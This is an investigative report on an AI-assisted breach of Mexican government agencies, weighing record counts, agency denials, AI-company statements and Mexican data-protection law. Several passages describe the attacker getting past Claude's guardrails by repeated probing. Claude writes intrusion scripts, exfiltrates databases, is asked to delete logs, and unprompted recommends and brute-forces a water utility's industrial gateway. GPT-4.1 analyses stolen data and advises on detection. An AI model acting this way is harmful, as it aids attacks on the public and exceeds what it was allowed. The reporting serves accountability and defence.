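Agencies often put off changing passwords stored in settings files because a change can stop every program that uses the password, and administrators may not know which programs those are. Hackread reports that Gambit's researchers thought the Mexican agencies did not change passwords often enough. SOCRadar credits tighter handling of credentials, among other measures, with helping Monterrey's water utility contain the attacker.

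A second login step, such as a code on the employee's phone, makes a stolen password much less useful. INE said in December that it had already made a second step compulsory for remote access and had purged its list of remote-access accounts. But a second step on the main login page doesn't necessarily protect other ways in, such as an SSH key, which often works without one.

Changing every employee's password may also not be enough after an attacker has controlled Active Directory, which uses a secret key to protect the Kerberos tickets it issues. An attacker who copies that key can forge tickets for any user, and these keep working after users change their passwords. Administrators have to reset the key twice because the system still accepts the previous one after the first reset. None of these accounts reports that the attacker copied such a key in Tamaulipas or at SAT, but anyone with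 full control of the directory could, so a careful agency would assume it was copied.

Accounts that the attacker created are a further problem because they have no real owner to notice that something is wrong. The February post mentions "backdoors to create fraudulent identities" without explaining what that means. An intruder with an administrator's access could add a fictitious employee, and one with the right access to a civil registry might be able to add a fictitious citizen, whose birth certificate would pass an official check because the registry had issued it. None of these sources reports that the attacker added or changed a civil record. The registry could look for such changes by comparing its database with a backup from before December 2025 or with the paper originals.

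## How many people the records cover

Gambit's count of 195 million taxpayer records is over 60 million higher than the number of people in Mexico. The World Bank's *México* gives a population of 130.9 million for 2024, and *Country Profile*, from the University of Denver's Pardee Center, forecasts 132.2 million for 2026. The official projection peaks at 147 million in 2053, according to CEIC's *Mexico Population Projection*.

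Some outlets still reported the number of records as a number of people. Gadget Review's *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies* says the attacker exposed the data of "195 million citizens", and Apostol refers to 195 million "individual identities". Apostol's wording probably comes from Eyal Sela's phrase "195 million identities", which Live Science quoted.

"Citizens" is the worse mistake, because Mexicans become citizens at 18. *Registro Nacional de Población*, a report by the federal audit office (ASF), gives a population of 132.8 million for 2024 and counts 36.7 million children with a CURP, which leaves about 96 million adults. Mexicans living abroad don't make up the difference, because the national CURP database includes them and had only 170.4 million entries at the end of 2024. That total was still about 28% more than the population, an excess the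 auditors blamed on duplicates and out-of-date entries.

### SAT's own count of taxpayers

SAT had 87,962,271 active taxpayers in January 2026, while the attacker was active. *Indicadores fiscales y de cumplimiento tributario* (IMCP, 2026), a bulletin from Mexico's institute of public accountants, and *Alcances y límites en la digitalización tributaria* (Hernández Reséndiz, 2026) both give this total. About 85.3 million of these taxpayers were individuals and 2.6 million were companies. Gambit's figure is 2.2 times as high, a difference of 107 million records.

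Companies explain very little of this, since they make up only 3% of the register and SAT's count already includes them.

Inactive registrations explain more. People who stop working for themselves can suspend their registration, but SAT keeps their details. Another audit, ASF's *Recaudación Tributaria*, found that 80.7 million of the 92.0 million taxpayers on the register were active at the end of 2021. If the proportion has stayed the same, SAT now has about 12 million inactive registrations.

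SAT may also keep data on registrations it has cancelled outright, which the audit may not have counted. El Cronista reported that the register lost 1,239,256 individuals in a single month, mostly employees and small taxpayers. But it would take more than 70 losses of that size to account for the rest of the gap.

Dead taxpayers can't account for the gap of 107 million either. Mexico registered about 762,000 deaths in 2025, according to *Estadísticas de Defunciones Registradas (EDR)* (2026) from INEGI, the national statistics office. At that rate, 107 million deaths would take 140 years. Many dead taxpayers are probably still in SAT's active count anyway, because until recently a dead person's RFC could stay active if the family never told SAT. El Cronista (2025) reports that a rule published in October 2025 lets SAT cancel the number itself once it has confirmed the death. Dead taxpayers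 therefore matter more for estimating how many of the people affected are alive.

| Part of the 195 million | Records | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active individuals | 85.3 million | SAT's count for January 2026 |
| Active companies | 2.6 million | SAT's count for January 2026 |
| Inactive registrations | About 12 million | 2021 proportion applied to 2026 |
| Unexplained | About 95 million | Total minus the rows above |

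The unexplained records are probably mostly extra rows about the same taxpayers. When someone moves house, a database often adds a row with the new address and keeps the old one. An average of two rows per registration would be enough to reach 195 million. SAT's published table of taxpayers by tax regime also seems to count some people more than once. It adds up to 92.5 million, 4.5 million more than the number of taxpayers, presumably because someone with a salary and rental income can appear under two regimes.

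Duplicate registrations could add some more. The 2021 audit attributes the register's growth partly to mass enrolments of employees and bank customers. A misspelled name or wrong birth date in such a batch can give someone a second RFC. But there is no published count of duplicates at SAT.

Another possible explanation is that SAT, which enrols people using their CURP, keeps a copy of the national population registry, though no account of the breach reports this. The 170.4 million valid CURPs, plus old ones cancelled after a death or an error, could come close to 195 million. In that case the data would cover nearly everyone in Mexico, including children. Gambit's researchers could check this quickly by looking for children in the recovered rows.

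### Civil, vehicle and property records

The April figure of 220 million civil records, which is lower than February's, is even further from a count of people. It comes from one city's registry. According to ASF, the national civil registry database, which combines data from all 31 states and Mexico City, had only 180.2 million birth records at the end of 2024.

Part of the count comes from people who appear more than once and people who have died. Mexico City's registry opened in 1861 (Savage Carmona, 2015). In a case before INFOCDMX, the city's transparency institute, the registry supplied statistics covering 1861 to 2021.

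Even so, the city can't have registered 220 million events. That would take 1.3 million a year on average since 1861, well above the number of deaths the whole country now registers each year. At a generous average of 300,000 events a year, the registry would have about 50 million certificates. The rest must be certificates from other states or extra rows, such as separate entries for parents and witnesses.

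So an estimate of the number of living people in the civil data should start from the city's population of about nine million, not from dividing 220 million by some number of records per person. Many residents were born elsewhere, but millions of people who were born or married in the city have since moved away. A full copy would probably cover 10 to 20 million living people, or many more if it includes certificates from other states.

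The vehicle count also looks too high to be a count of owners. Mexico had 61.3 million vehicles in circulation in 2024, according to INEGI's *99 datos México* (2025). The 15.5 million records from Estado de México equal a quarter of that total, but the state has only about an eighth of the population. Its database probably includes scrapped vehicles and previous owners, and some people and companies own several vehicles. The records might cover 5 to 10 million living people. The 3.6 million property owner records and 2.28 million property records would add fewer people than there are records, since many property owners also own a vehicle.

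### Whether the records fit in 150 gigabytes

A gigabyte is a billion bytes, and one character of plain text usually takes up one byte. Dividing the 150 gigabytes of stolen data by the number of records gives the average space available for each record.

| Records included | Number | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| SAT taxpayer records | 195 million | 769 bytes |
| Taxpayer, civil, vehicle and property records | 436.4 million | 344 bytes |
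| The same, plus SAT's directory entries | 488.4 million | 307 bytes |

The second row is the fairest test because it combines 195 million taxpayer records, 220 million civil records, 15.5 million vehicle records and the two property files. If the non-tax counts are right, tax data can't have taken up all the space.

About 340 bytes holds two or three lines of text. A basic taxpayer record takes about 200 characters: 13 for the RFC, 18 for the CURP, about 30 for a full name, about 100 for an address, and the rest for a tax regime, a couple of dates and the separators between fields.

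A birth record is slightly longer. In the national database it includes the child's name and sex, the parents' names and nationalities, the dates and places of birth and registration, the CURP, and a reference to the original certificate, according to ASF. That comes to about 250 characters.

At those lengths, the taxpayer records would take up 39 gigabytes and the civil records 55. Vehicle and property records of about 200 characters each would add four, for a total of about 98 gigabytes. So the records Gambit counted would fit in 150 gigabytes, with about 50 left for everything else the attacker took. But some export formats repeat every field name in every row, which can double the size of a file. The records would then fit only if the attacker had compressed them.

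The stolen data is far too small to include a scanned document for every record. A modest-quality scan of one page takes up about 100 kilobytes, roughly 300 times the average space available per record. Scans of 220 million certificates would need 22 terabytes, almost 150 times the size of all the stolen data. Photographs of faces would also take up too much space, so the attacker could have taken images of some people, but not of everyone in the headline counts.

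The haul would contain more text if the 150 gigabytes is the size of compressed files. Compression software replaces repeated text with short references, and a register repeats the same surnames, towns and street names millions of times. If compression had shrunk the text to a fifth of its original size, the haul would contain 750 gigabytes of text, or about 1,700 bytes per record. That is enough to add old addresses or a few years of income totals. Compression would make little difference to scans and photographs, because common image formats are already compressed.

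The size check can rule out a claim but can't confirm one. The claimed number of records could fit in 150 gigabytes even if much of the stolen data was actually emails or server backups.

### If the attacker only looked up some of the data

Gambit says the attacker copied SAT's taxpayer records, but the lookup service also let the attacker read them without copying the database. Data that the attacker only looked up would take up almost none of the 150 gigabytes. If the 150 gigabytes included none of SAT's taxpayer records, the civil, vehicle and property records would average about 620 bytes each.

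The attacker is unlikely to have copied the whole register through the lookup service. Retrieving 195 million records that way would have required about 46 lookups every second for the full seven weeks of the campaign. Exporting the table directly from the database would have been much easier. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server, all 150 gigabytes would transfer in under four hours. If the attacker did take the full register, the command logs should contain traces of such an export.

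If there was no such export, the attacker could still have looked up nearly any taxpayer while they had access, so about the same number of people would have been exposed. But the attacker may have kept data on far fewer of them.

### An estimate of living people

SAT's count of 85.3 million active individuals is the best basis for an estimate, because every other large file covers a single city or state. Subtracting up to five million for people who have died (more than six years of deaths at the 2025 rate) leaves 80 to 85 million. Many of these people have never filed a tax return, since SAT lists about 20 million taxpayers as having no tax obligations.

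The upper end of the range also counts living people whose registration is inactive, which could bring the total close to Mexico's adult population of about 96 million. The civil registry would add a few million children. The files overlap too much for their separate estimates to be added together, since a driver in Estado de México who was born in Mexico City could be in all of them.

| What the attacker copied | Living people covered |
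|---|---|
| All of SAT's register, with a copy of the population registry | Up to about 130 million |
| All of SAT's register, and the other files | 80 to 100 million |
| The civil, vehicle and property files, but little from SAT | Roughly 10 to 25 million |
| The vehicle and property files, but little from SAT or the civil registry | Roughly 5 to 10 million |

The last two rows are much rougher than the second, because no official count shows how many different people are in those files.

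If Gambit is right that the attacker copied SAT's register, the stolen data probably covers 80 to 100 million living people, including most adults in Mexico. This estimate assumes that the copy includes all active taxpayers and that most of the extra rows are duplicates. If the attacker copied only part of the register, the number could be as low as 5 to 10 million.

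## What the agencies, the AI companies and other investigators said

The highest estimates of how many people were affected depend on a theft that SAT says it can find no sign of. INE also said it had found no breach, and Jalisco's government denied one outright. The response from Monterrey's water utility covered only the months before the attacker reportedly arrived.

These replies are a sentence or two long, and all come from two versions of one news story. SAT and the water utility had not answered when Claims Journal carried the first version on 25 February. A later version, Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026), adds replies from both.

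| Body | Reply to Bloomberg | Version of the story |
|---|---|---|
| INE | Had not identified any breach or unauthorised access "in recent months" | 25 February |
| Jalisco | Denied a breach and said only federal networks were affected | 25 February |
| SAT | Had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach | Later update |
| Monterrey's water utility | Had detected no intrusions or major vulnerabilities in the second half of 2025 | Later update |
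| Estado de México, Michoacán, Tamaulipas | No reply | Both |
| Mexico City's civil registry | No reply | Both |
| Mexico City's health department | Not named in the story | Neither |

Bloomberg also approached ATDT (Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones), the federal agency responsible for government technology and cybersecurity policy. ATDT said cybersecurity was a priority but did not comment on the breaches.

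The bodies that did not reply hold most of the data outside SAT, including the civil registry records, the vehicle records and both property files, so the story contains no official denial or confirmation for any of those. According to VPN Central, the Mexican authorities had still not publicly confirmed the breach when Dark Reading covered it in March.

### The December notice

In a brief statement in December, Mexican officials said they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, according to Bloomberg. Bloomberg said it was unclear whether this was related to the attack that Gambit found.

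SABG (Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno), the ministry that supervises personal data protection, opened investigations on its own initiative on 31 December 2025, after public reports and its own monitoring pointed to a possible leak, according to Particle.news' *Mexico Opens Probe Into Suspected Breach of Public Personal Data*. Its statement did not name the institutions involved. Mexican media named SAT, the social security institute IMSS and the government's jobs website, relying on posts on the deep web. The broadcaster MVS's page *Advierte Anticorrupción por riesgo en el uso de datos personales* (2026) describes a hack affecting more than 20 public institutions.

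The notice was almost certainly about something else. The attacker Gambit described had started only four days earlier and by 4 January had compromised six government bodies, not 20. Nobody has reported that this attacker advertised any data, whereas the December stories began with people advertising data.

In one of those stories, someone was offering 120,000 electronic invoices for sale and claimed to have bypassed the login checks behind Factura SAT Móvil, the invoicing app run by the tax authority, SAT. Mexico Business News reported SAT's denial on 30 December. According to El Cronista, SAT had examined the app's infrastructure and found no hack, no compromised taxpayer data and no vulnerability. The denial did not cover the servers reached by the attacker Gambit described. But SAT also said it could guarantee the security of the data it stores, and if Gambit's dates are right, the attacker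 was probably already in its network by then.

SABG's investigations could still have grown to include the Gambit breach. In March, Mexico Business News reported that the ministry had opened several investigations into the origin of "these breaches", meaning the ones Gambit described, to find out whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their logins. Particle.news describes the December investigations in nearly the same terms, so the March article may be about those, not new ones. It is hard to tell because the ministry kept the process confidential.

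### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic confirmed more than any Mexican agency did. A representative told Bloomberg that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. The representative also said the attacker had bypassed Claude's guardrails by probing it repeatedly. Anthropic's statement is good evidence that the conversations Gambit found are real, because the company could check Gambit's transcripts against its own records and had little reason to admit these things unless they were true.

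Anthropic's account is much weaker evidence about the stolen data. Claude Code sends the user's prompts and the output of commands to Anthropic, where the model works out the next step. If a database search returned ten taxpayers' details, Anthropic's systems would normally have received them too. But a command that copies an entire database to another server may return only a completion message. Anthropic could probably tell which systems the attacker reached through Claude, and perhaps that some downloads began, but it would struggle to count the records. Anthropic's statement to Bloomberg did not confirm which agencies lost data or how much, and neither did OpenAI.

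VPN Central found no post about the case on the two companies' websites. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but its case studies of cyberattacks don't include the Mexican breach. The omission is a little surprising given the size of the breach, but the report covers only a selection of cases, so this doesn't suggest that Anthropic now doubts what it told Bloomberg.

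OpenAI's statement is harder to reconcile with Gambit's findings. The company said it had identified the attacker's attempts to use its models in ways that break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Yet Gambit counted 2,597 reports that GPT-4.1 wrote from SAT's server data. Dragos, which examined Gambit's files on the water utility, also describes GPT models processing the collected data and writing up the results in Spanish.

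The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was referring only to the requests it had caught. The attacker's script sent server data to GPT-4.1 automatically, and a request to summarise a server's settings looks like ordinary system administration. A model could easily comply with thousands of such requests while refusing openly criminal ones, and OpenAI's staff might have noticed only the refusals.

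Part of the conflict remains. According to Gambit, the attacker also asked ChatGPT how to move through the networks and how likely the operation was to be detected. Those questions are much more suspicious, and Gambit says ChatGPT answered them.

OpenAI may also have missed some of the accounts. Anthropic's September report describes other attackers who used AI through access keys stolen from paying customers, so their activity looked like the customers' own. Nobody has reported that this happened in the Mexican case. If OpenAI still has records from that period, it could check by searching them for the text of one of the 2,597 reports. A match would show which account the attacker used and whether the model complied.

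### Which investigators had their own evidence

Besides Gambit, five security companies have published findings about the breach or about a later campaign that may be connected to it. Only Dragos worked from files that Gambit supplied. CloudSEK's *Operation Escaneo* and Unit 42's research cover the later campaign.

| Company | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Dragos | More than 350 of Gambit's files, mostly scripts written by AI | A break-in at Monterrey's water utility |
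| Trend Micro | Files and AI conversations on one of the attacker's servers | Break-ins at six Mexican government bodies, which it does not name |
| Oasis Security | Files on a server in the United States | Tax, civil registry and water-utility material |
| CloudSEK | Files on a different exposed server | A campaign against Mexico and other countries |
| Unit 42 | An intrusion in April 2026 and the servers behind it | More activity in the campaign CloudSEK described |

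Oasis Security provides the best outside evidence that the attacker copied data as well as reading it. Its researchers found extracted records containing personal information; folders of birth, marriage and death records; and a script for pulling large amounts of data from an Oracle database.

They also found a folder named "dump_sellos_sat". *Sellos* means seals, and Mexican businesses use digital seal certificates from SAT to sign their electronic invoices, so the folder may contain data about those certificates. Oasis says only that the files potentially relate to a tax administration. The name alone doesn't show whether the folder held any of the private keys needed to sign a false invoice in a company's name.

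Trend Micro found that the attacker had Claude back up databases with SQL, the standard language for querying them, and then download the backup files. This method can copy a whole database, so it makes Gambit's claims of bulk copying more plausible. But Trend Micro doesn't link the method to SAT or any other named agency, and says only that "some cases" ended in theft. At least one of the six bodies may therefore have lost no data in that first week.

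Trend Micro also reports that the attacker compromised private companies in finance, aviation and retail. One of the finance companies could be the unnamed financial institution in Gambit's February press release.

Gambit, Trend Micro and Oasis agree that the breach happened, but their accounts are not fully independent. All three relied on files that the same attacker left behind, and they may have read some of the same ones. If an AI-written summary gave an inflated number, all three could have seen it. Oasis does not explain how it arrived at 150 gigabytes, a figure Gambit had published almost six weeks earlier.

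Neither CloudSEK nor Unit 42 checked what Gambit says the attacker took from the nine agencies. Their own evidence is extensive but mostly concerns other thefts. The server CloudSEK examined held more than 1.3 million personal records from one transport provider, along with 407 megabytes of Active Directory account data. Unit 42 watched the attackers struggle to copy the same kind of account data from a transport organisation in April.

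Similar tools don't prove that the two campaigns had the same attacker. Trend Micro and CloudSEK each found Chisel and Neo-reGeorg, two programs that carry an intruder's traffic into a private network. But Trend Micro also found these programs in attacks on Brazilian financial companies by what appears to be a separate, Portuguese-speaking group. The internet address that appears in both Oasis's and Unit 42's research is a better lead, though it has weaknesses.

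The outside evidence also covers some agencies much better than others. Oasis's list of targets includes entities associated with Mexico City, Michoacán and Tamaulipas, as well as federal agencies, civil registries and public utilities. It does not name INE or Jalisco, and Trend Micro does not name any of its six agencies. The public evidence about INE and Jalisco therefore comes almost entirely from Gambit.

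### SAT's access logs

SAT told Bloomberg that it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, which is a narrower claim than saying that none took place. This makes an obvious break-in, such as a burst of logins from an unknown account, less likely, at least in the logs it reviewed.

An intruder with a valid login can leave an access log that looks normal. Gambit says the attacker had credentials that worked across SAT's network, so the log would show an employee or administrator signing in. The attacker had asked Claude to delete logs. It is unclear which logs SAT reviewed, and records of visits to its public website would show little about an intruder moving between internal servers.

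SAT's denial is therefore weak compared with Gambit's command logs, Oasis's files and Anthropic's confirmation that the activity took place. Its case would be stronger if it had also checked its database logs and records of outgoing traffic, because deleting the history on one server doesn't remove records kept on another machine.

SAT could also test Gambit's claim without relying on its own logs. If the AI-written reports that SOCRadar describes give the names, network addresses and settings of the 305 SAT servers, SAT can compare these details with its actual servers. An outsider might guess a few server names but not the settings of 305 machines. A match would therefore show that someone had obtained information from inside the network, though SAT would still need to find out how much taxpayer data left it.

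### INE and Jalisco

INE, like SAT, reported only what it had noticed, so its reply could be true even if an intrusion went undetected. But INE's position is harder to dismiss than SAT's, because the 13,800 voter card records could have come from another organisation's copies.

Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* lists access to "electoral infrastructure" among Gambit's findings. The figures in the April report are for voter records, although the phrase suggests access to the systems that run elections. None of the companies that examined the attacker's files reports interference with voting or vote counting. Check Point is relaying Gambit's findings, so its summary adds no further evidence against INE's denial.

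The addresses in the 13,800 records could help show where the records came from. If nearly all the cardholders live in Jalisco or Estado de México, the attacker probably found the cards in that state's files. Addresses across the country would fit a national database better, although a bank or political party could also have one. INE could get a more direct answer by checking whether the server in Gambit's logs is its own.

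Jalisco's denial is the broadest, and its claim that the attack affected only federal networks conflicts with SAT's reply. Bloomberg doesn't explain how Jalisco knew what had happened on federal networks, and the state may have been repeating news coverage.

Jalisco responded in February, before the April report described the damage in detail. Its administrators can easily check whether they have the 38 database servers and the group of 13 machines that Gambit described. A mismatch would badly damage Gambit's account, while a match would support it without proving the breach, since the same numbers could have come from a contractor or a purchasing document.

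The state could then check the login records of the consoles that manage those machines, and use a clean copy of the operating system to search its servers for the rootkits Gambit reported. Even one confirmed rootkit would disprove the claim that the attack affected only federal networks. Proving that no breach occurred is much harder, but clean disks and complete logs from before December would make Jalisco's denial far more convincing.

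Someone also needs to compare the 17,000 domestic violence records with the state's files. Those records would be the most dangerous to publish as proof, so a few people bound to secrecy would have to compare them. If the records match, the state would have to find out whether they came from its servers or from another organisation that helps victims.

### Monterrey's water utility

The utility told Bloomberg that it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025. It did not deny a break-in in January 2026, when Dragos says the break-in happened, so both accounts can be true. The utility may have answered for 2025 because the first version of Bloomberg's story said the hacking began in December.

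Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) names the utility as Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey and says it serves about five million people. Dragos found that the attacker had gained extensive access to the utility's office network. Oasis provides some outside support for this, having found a file of database passwords for a regional water and wastewater system that it does not name but that is probably this one.

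The attacker asked Claude to explore the utility's office network, and Claude found a server running a vNode gateway, which passes data between industrial equipment and office computers. The attacker was not initially looking for industrial systems and had not told Claude to look for them, but Claude identified the gateway as a possible route to the utility's control systems and recommended it as a target.

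The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and made lists of possible passwords, combining factory defaults with credentials linked to the utility. It then tried them automatically, but none worked. The attacker gave up and went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek.

Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, and SecurityWeek adds that the attacker gained no view of how the industrial equipment was operating. Dragos based its conclusion on the attacker's files, so it could have missed an attempt that left no trace in them. But the files record the failed attempts in detail, and the attacker had no obvious reason to delete only the record of a successful one.

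One script also connects the utility breach to the SAT breach. Dragos describes a 17,000-line script called BACKUPOSINT, written entirely by Claude, which the attacker used after getting into a network. Its 49 modules did jobs such as collecting passwords and reading databases. SC Media reports that a tool of the same name collected the data from the 305 servers that GPT-4.1 analysed. This makes it more likely that the same attacker was behind both breaches, although the evidence in both cases comes from Gambit.

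*AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by Dragos, refers to 11 government organisations plus the utility as victims, while Gambit counts nine victims, including the utility. Dragos may have counted some agencies within a state separately, or used an earlier list.

The utility could check most of this in the gateway's login records for January 2026. An automated attack should have left a long run of failed attempts, unless the gateway doesn't record them or has already deleted those records. The records would also show which office computer the attempts came from and whether any succeeded.

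## What the Mexican government did afterwards

A Mexican public body must tell people about a serious breach of their data, but only after it has confirmed the breach. SAT and INE say they found no breach, and Jalisco denies that one happened, so by their own accounts none of them has anyone to notify.

The duty comes from Mexico's data protection law for public bodies, which the Cámara de Diputados (2025) publishes under the title *Ley General de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados*. The law took effect in March 2025, nine months before the attack began.

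### The duty to notify

Article 32's definition of a breach includes unauthorised access as well as theft and unauthorised copying, so an agency can't avoid its duties by showing that the attacker only read the data. The lookup service would count as a breach at SAT even if the attacker never copied the taxpayer register. The law is less clear about records that an attacker could have opened but didn't, such as most of the voter records that Gambit describes as accessible.

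| Article | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 | Find the cause and take steps to prevent a repeat |
| 33 | Keep a log of breaches, with the date, cause and repairs |
| 34 | Tell the people affected and the supervising authority "without any delay" |
| 35 | Explain what happened, which data it involved, what people can do to protect themselves, what the agency has done, and where to find out more |

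Article 34 applies only to breaches that significantly affect people's "property or moral rights". Moral rights in Mexican law include honour, reputation and private life. Theft of names, addresses and taxpayer numbers would probably meet this test because it exposes people to fraud, and theft of records about domestic violence victims certainly would.

The law sets no deadline in hours or days for telling people about a breach. The duty begins once the agency has confirmed the breach and started to organise a full review of the damage. Read literally, this lets an agency delay telling people by delaying the review. On a stricter reading, "without any delay" also covers the review, since Article 31 already requires the agency to look for the cause. Article 34 has no rule for a breach that outsiders report and the agency denies.

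It is unclear whether any of the nine bodies has notified anyone. SAT very probably hasn't sent a general notice, because one sent to tens of millions of taxpayers would have been major news. A smaller notice could have gone unreported. Jalisco, for example, could have contacted the domestic violence victims privately, and would have had good reason to avoid publicity. Ordinary letters could have put victims at risk, since some may still live with the person they reported.

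Notifying everyone would be difficult even for a willing agency. SAT could email most active taxpayers, but a civil registry may have no current contact details for someone whose birth it recorded 50 years ago. When contacting each person directly would take disproportionate effort, Article 20 lets public bodies use mass media for privacy notices, which explain how they use personal data. Articles 34 and 35 contain no such option for breach notices.

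### Penalties

Article 132 lists 14 grounds for sanctions. Two fit this breach well: failing to set up the required security measures, and suffering a breach because those measures were missing. Failing to notify people is not on the list. A supervisor could try to punish that under the ground for handling data in violation of the law's duties, but would have to show that the official did so intentionally.

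Oddly, the law makes it a serious offence for an official to answer late when someone asks to see their own data, but treats a breach caused by missing security measures as serious only if it is a repeat offence.

SABG, the ministry that supervises data protection in the federal government, refers these offences to the agency's internal control office or an equivalent body instead of punishing officials itself. Under Article 136, it has 15 working days after learning the facts to send a complaint and the evidence.

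SABG can impose fines directly under Article 122, but only to make people obey its decisions. The fines range from 150 to 1,500 times a daily unit that the government adjusts for inflation, or about 17,000 to 170,000 pesos at the unit's 2025 value. SABG can double the fine for repeat offenders. Officials can't use public funds to pay. SAT collects the fines that federal authorities impose, including any on its own staff.

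### From INAI to SABG

Until 2025, the national data protection regulator was INAI, an institute independent of the government. A constitutional reform in December 2024 abolished it. The federal audit office, Auditoría Superior de la Federación (2025), explains that INAI's data protection functions passed to SABG and to internal control offices, while the rules and duties stayed in place. INAI's staff, files and computer systems went to SABG.

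In October 2025, less than three months before the attack, the Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno (SABG) issued a register of the bodies it supervises, the *Acuerdo por el que se emite el Padrón de Sujetos Obligados*. But its authority over public bodies is mostly limited to federal ones, and it directly supervises only SAT among the nine victims Gambit reported.

The 2025 law makes INE's own internal control office responsible for supervising it. Mexico City's *Ley de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados* gives the main supervisory role to the city comptroller's office. Michoacán's 2026 law puts the state's public bodies under the internal comptrollers of each branch of government. States that had not yet passed a new law kept their old supervisory bodies.

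| Body | Data protection supervisor |
|---|---|
| SAT | SABG |
| INE | Its own internal control office |
| Mexico City's civil registry and health department | Mainly the city comptroller's office |
| Michoacán | The state's internal comptrollers |
| Jalisco, Estado de México, Tamaulipas | Each state's comptrollers, or its old supervisory body until it passes a new law |
| Monterrey's water utility | The same arrangement in the state of Nuevo León |

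The nine victims therefore have eight sets of supervisors, and each set can see only part of what the attacker did. An investigator in Jalisco who found a rootkit would have to ask Mexico City or SABG whether they had found the same software.

Critics of the reform object most to the loss of independence. Article 19 (2026), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, describes INAI as a counterweight to all three levels of government and says the system around it was "deliberately weakened". SABG is a ministry in the same federal government as SAT, which said it found no evidence of a breach. If SABG confirmed Gambit's account, it would contradict SAT and acknowledge one of the largest losses of personal data in the government's history.

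In the government's favour, the reform kept the legal duties, and SABG has strong powers to investigate. Article 115 bars agencies from refusing it documents or database access, even on grounds of confidentiality, so SABG could compare Gambit's list of 305 servers with SAT's real ones and read SAT's database logs. SABG has the means to reach a conclusion, though one from INAI would have been easier to trust because INAI was independent.

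### SABG's findings of October 2026

SABG's record gives some idea of how it treats other parts of the government. According to its second annual report, as covered in El Economista's *Filtran datos en el IMSS, SAT e Hipotecaria Federal* (2 October 2026), the ministry opened 122 investigations and 60 verifications (formal inspections) in the public sector between 1 September 2025 and 30 June 2026. That period covers the whole attack and the four months after it.

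The annual report highlights four cases. They involve nine national health institutes, the social security institute IMSS, SAT, and Sociedad Hipotecaria Federal (SHF), a state bank that finances housing.

| Body | What SABG found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine health institutes | Their system for electronic medical records lacked the required security certification | An order to correct policies, update systems and train staff within 40 working days |
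| IMSS | An employee copied a database of insured people from a chronic disease programme and posted it online | Referral to the authorities that decide on administrative and criminal liability |
| SHF | Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread after someone connected from outside with valid credentials | Security measures and a referral to SHF's internal control office |
| SAT | An employee extracted one taxpayer's data without justification, and the data then appeared as a sample of data for sale | A criminal complaint by SAT's internal control office |

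The SAT case involved an employee with authorised access and the data of one taxpayer, so it is separate from the breach Gambit reported, which involved an outsider and millions of records. The case may have come out of the investigations that SABG opened on 31 December 2025, when people were already advertising supposed SAT data online. If so, it helps explain those adverts. The sample was genuine, but an employee could have produced it by looking up one person, so it did not prove that the seller had a database.

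The case is also relevant to SAT's statement that its access logs showed no breach. SABG and SAT identified the employee through a joint forensic investigation, probably using records of who had looked up that taxpayer. This suggests that SAT can trace individual lookups made through its normal systems. If the attacker had used those systems, similar records should show it. But an attacker who connected directly to the database could have bypassed those systems and left no such records.

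El Economista mentions only SABG's action against the SAT employee and no order to SAT itself, whereas the health institutes had to repair their systems. The action against the employee is some evidence that SABG does not simply protect other government agencies. But it is much easier for a government to prosecute one employee than to admit that an outsider had access to the whole taxpayer register.

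El Economista's summary doesn't mention the attacker Gambit described. SABG may still have looked into the breach, because the summary covers only the highlighted cases and SABG may have kept an open investigation confidential. Article 118 limits a verification to 50 working days, about ten weeks, so one that began in March would have ended before the annual report's cut-off date. But Article 116 allows preliminary investigations and sets no time limit for them, and SABG's inquiries may still be at that stage.

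SABG is tougher on companies, at least in the fines it imposes. It resolved 71 sanction cases against private firms in the same period, with fines of 118.5 million pesos, or about 1.7 million per case. It is also drafting a new data protection law for the private sector. The ministry has been more open about private companies too. Its December notice did not name the public institutions under investigation, but in September 2026 the ministry named Aeroméxico as the possible source of a database on Telegram, according to Cuarto Poder's *Advierten por presunta filtración de base de datos*.

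### Complaints and criminal investigations

El Economista reports a criminal complaint in only one of the four highlighted cases, the one involving the SAT employee. That complaint is unrelated to the AI-assisted attack. It is unclear whether federal prosecutors, the audit office or Congress have opened inquiries into the attack.

Anyone can ask SABG to inspect SAT. Article 116 allows complaints from people who think an agency has mishandled their data and from anyone who learns of a possible violation. Article 117 requires the complainant's name, contact details and signature, the name of the agency, and an account of the facts with any evidence the complainant has. A journalist or civil society group could therefore base a complaint on Gambit's April report without showing that their own records were in the stolen files.

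The right to complain expires a year after the events, and the attack began on 27 December 2025. If SABG treats the attack as one continuous event, the year runs from its last day and ends in mid-February 2027. A complainant could also argue that SAT's failure to notify people is still going on. SABG can also open a verification on its own initiative if it has evidence of a violation, and Article 116 doesn't apply the one-year limit to those cases.

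### The federal cybersecurity policy

The government's main plan for preventing attacks like this is ATDT's *Política General de Ciberseguridad para la Administración Pública Federal*, a cybersecurity policy for the federal administration. The policy has no issue date, but it cites figures for 2024 and measures agencies' progress from a 2025 baseline, so ATDT probably wrote it before the attack or shortly after it began. It doesn't mention the breach and is better evidence of what the government already planned than of how it responded.

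The policy binds federal ministries and agencies, except the army, the navy and the national intelligence centre. It covers only one of the nine bodies on Gambit's list, SAT, because INE is independent and the other seven belong to state governments or Mexico City.

Gambit said that unpatched software, old passwords and networks with no internal divisions helped the attacker. The policy deals directly with two of these weaknesses.

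| Weakness | What the policy requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | Constant scanning, with priority for the most severe flaws and those that attackers already exploit | The time limit, since it gives 15 days for critical flaws only as an example |
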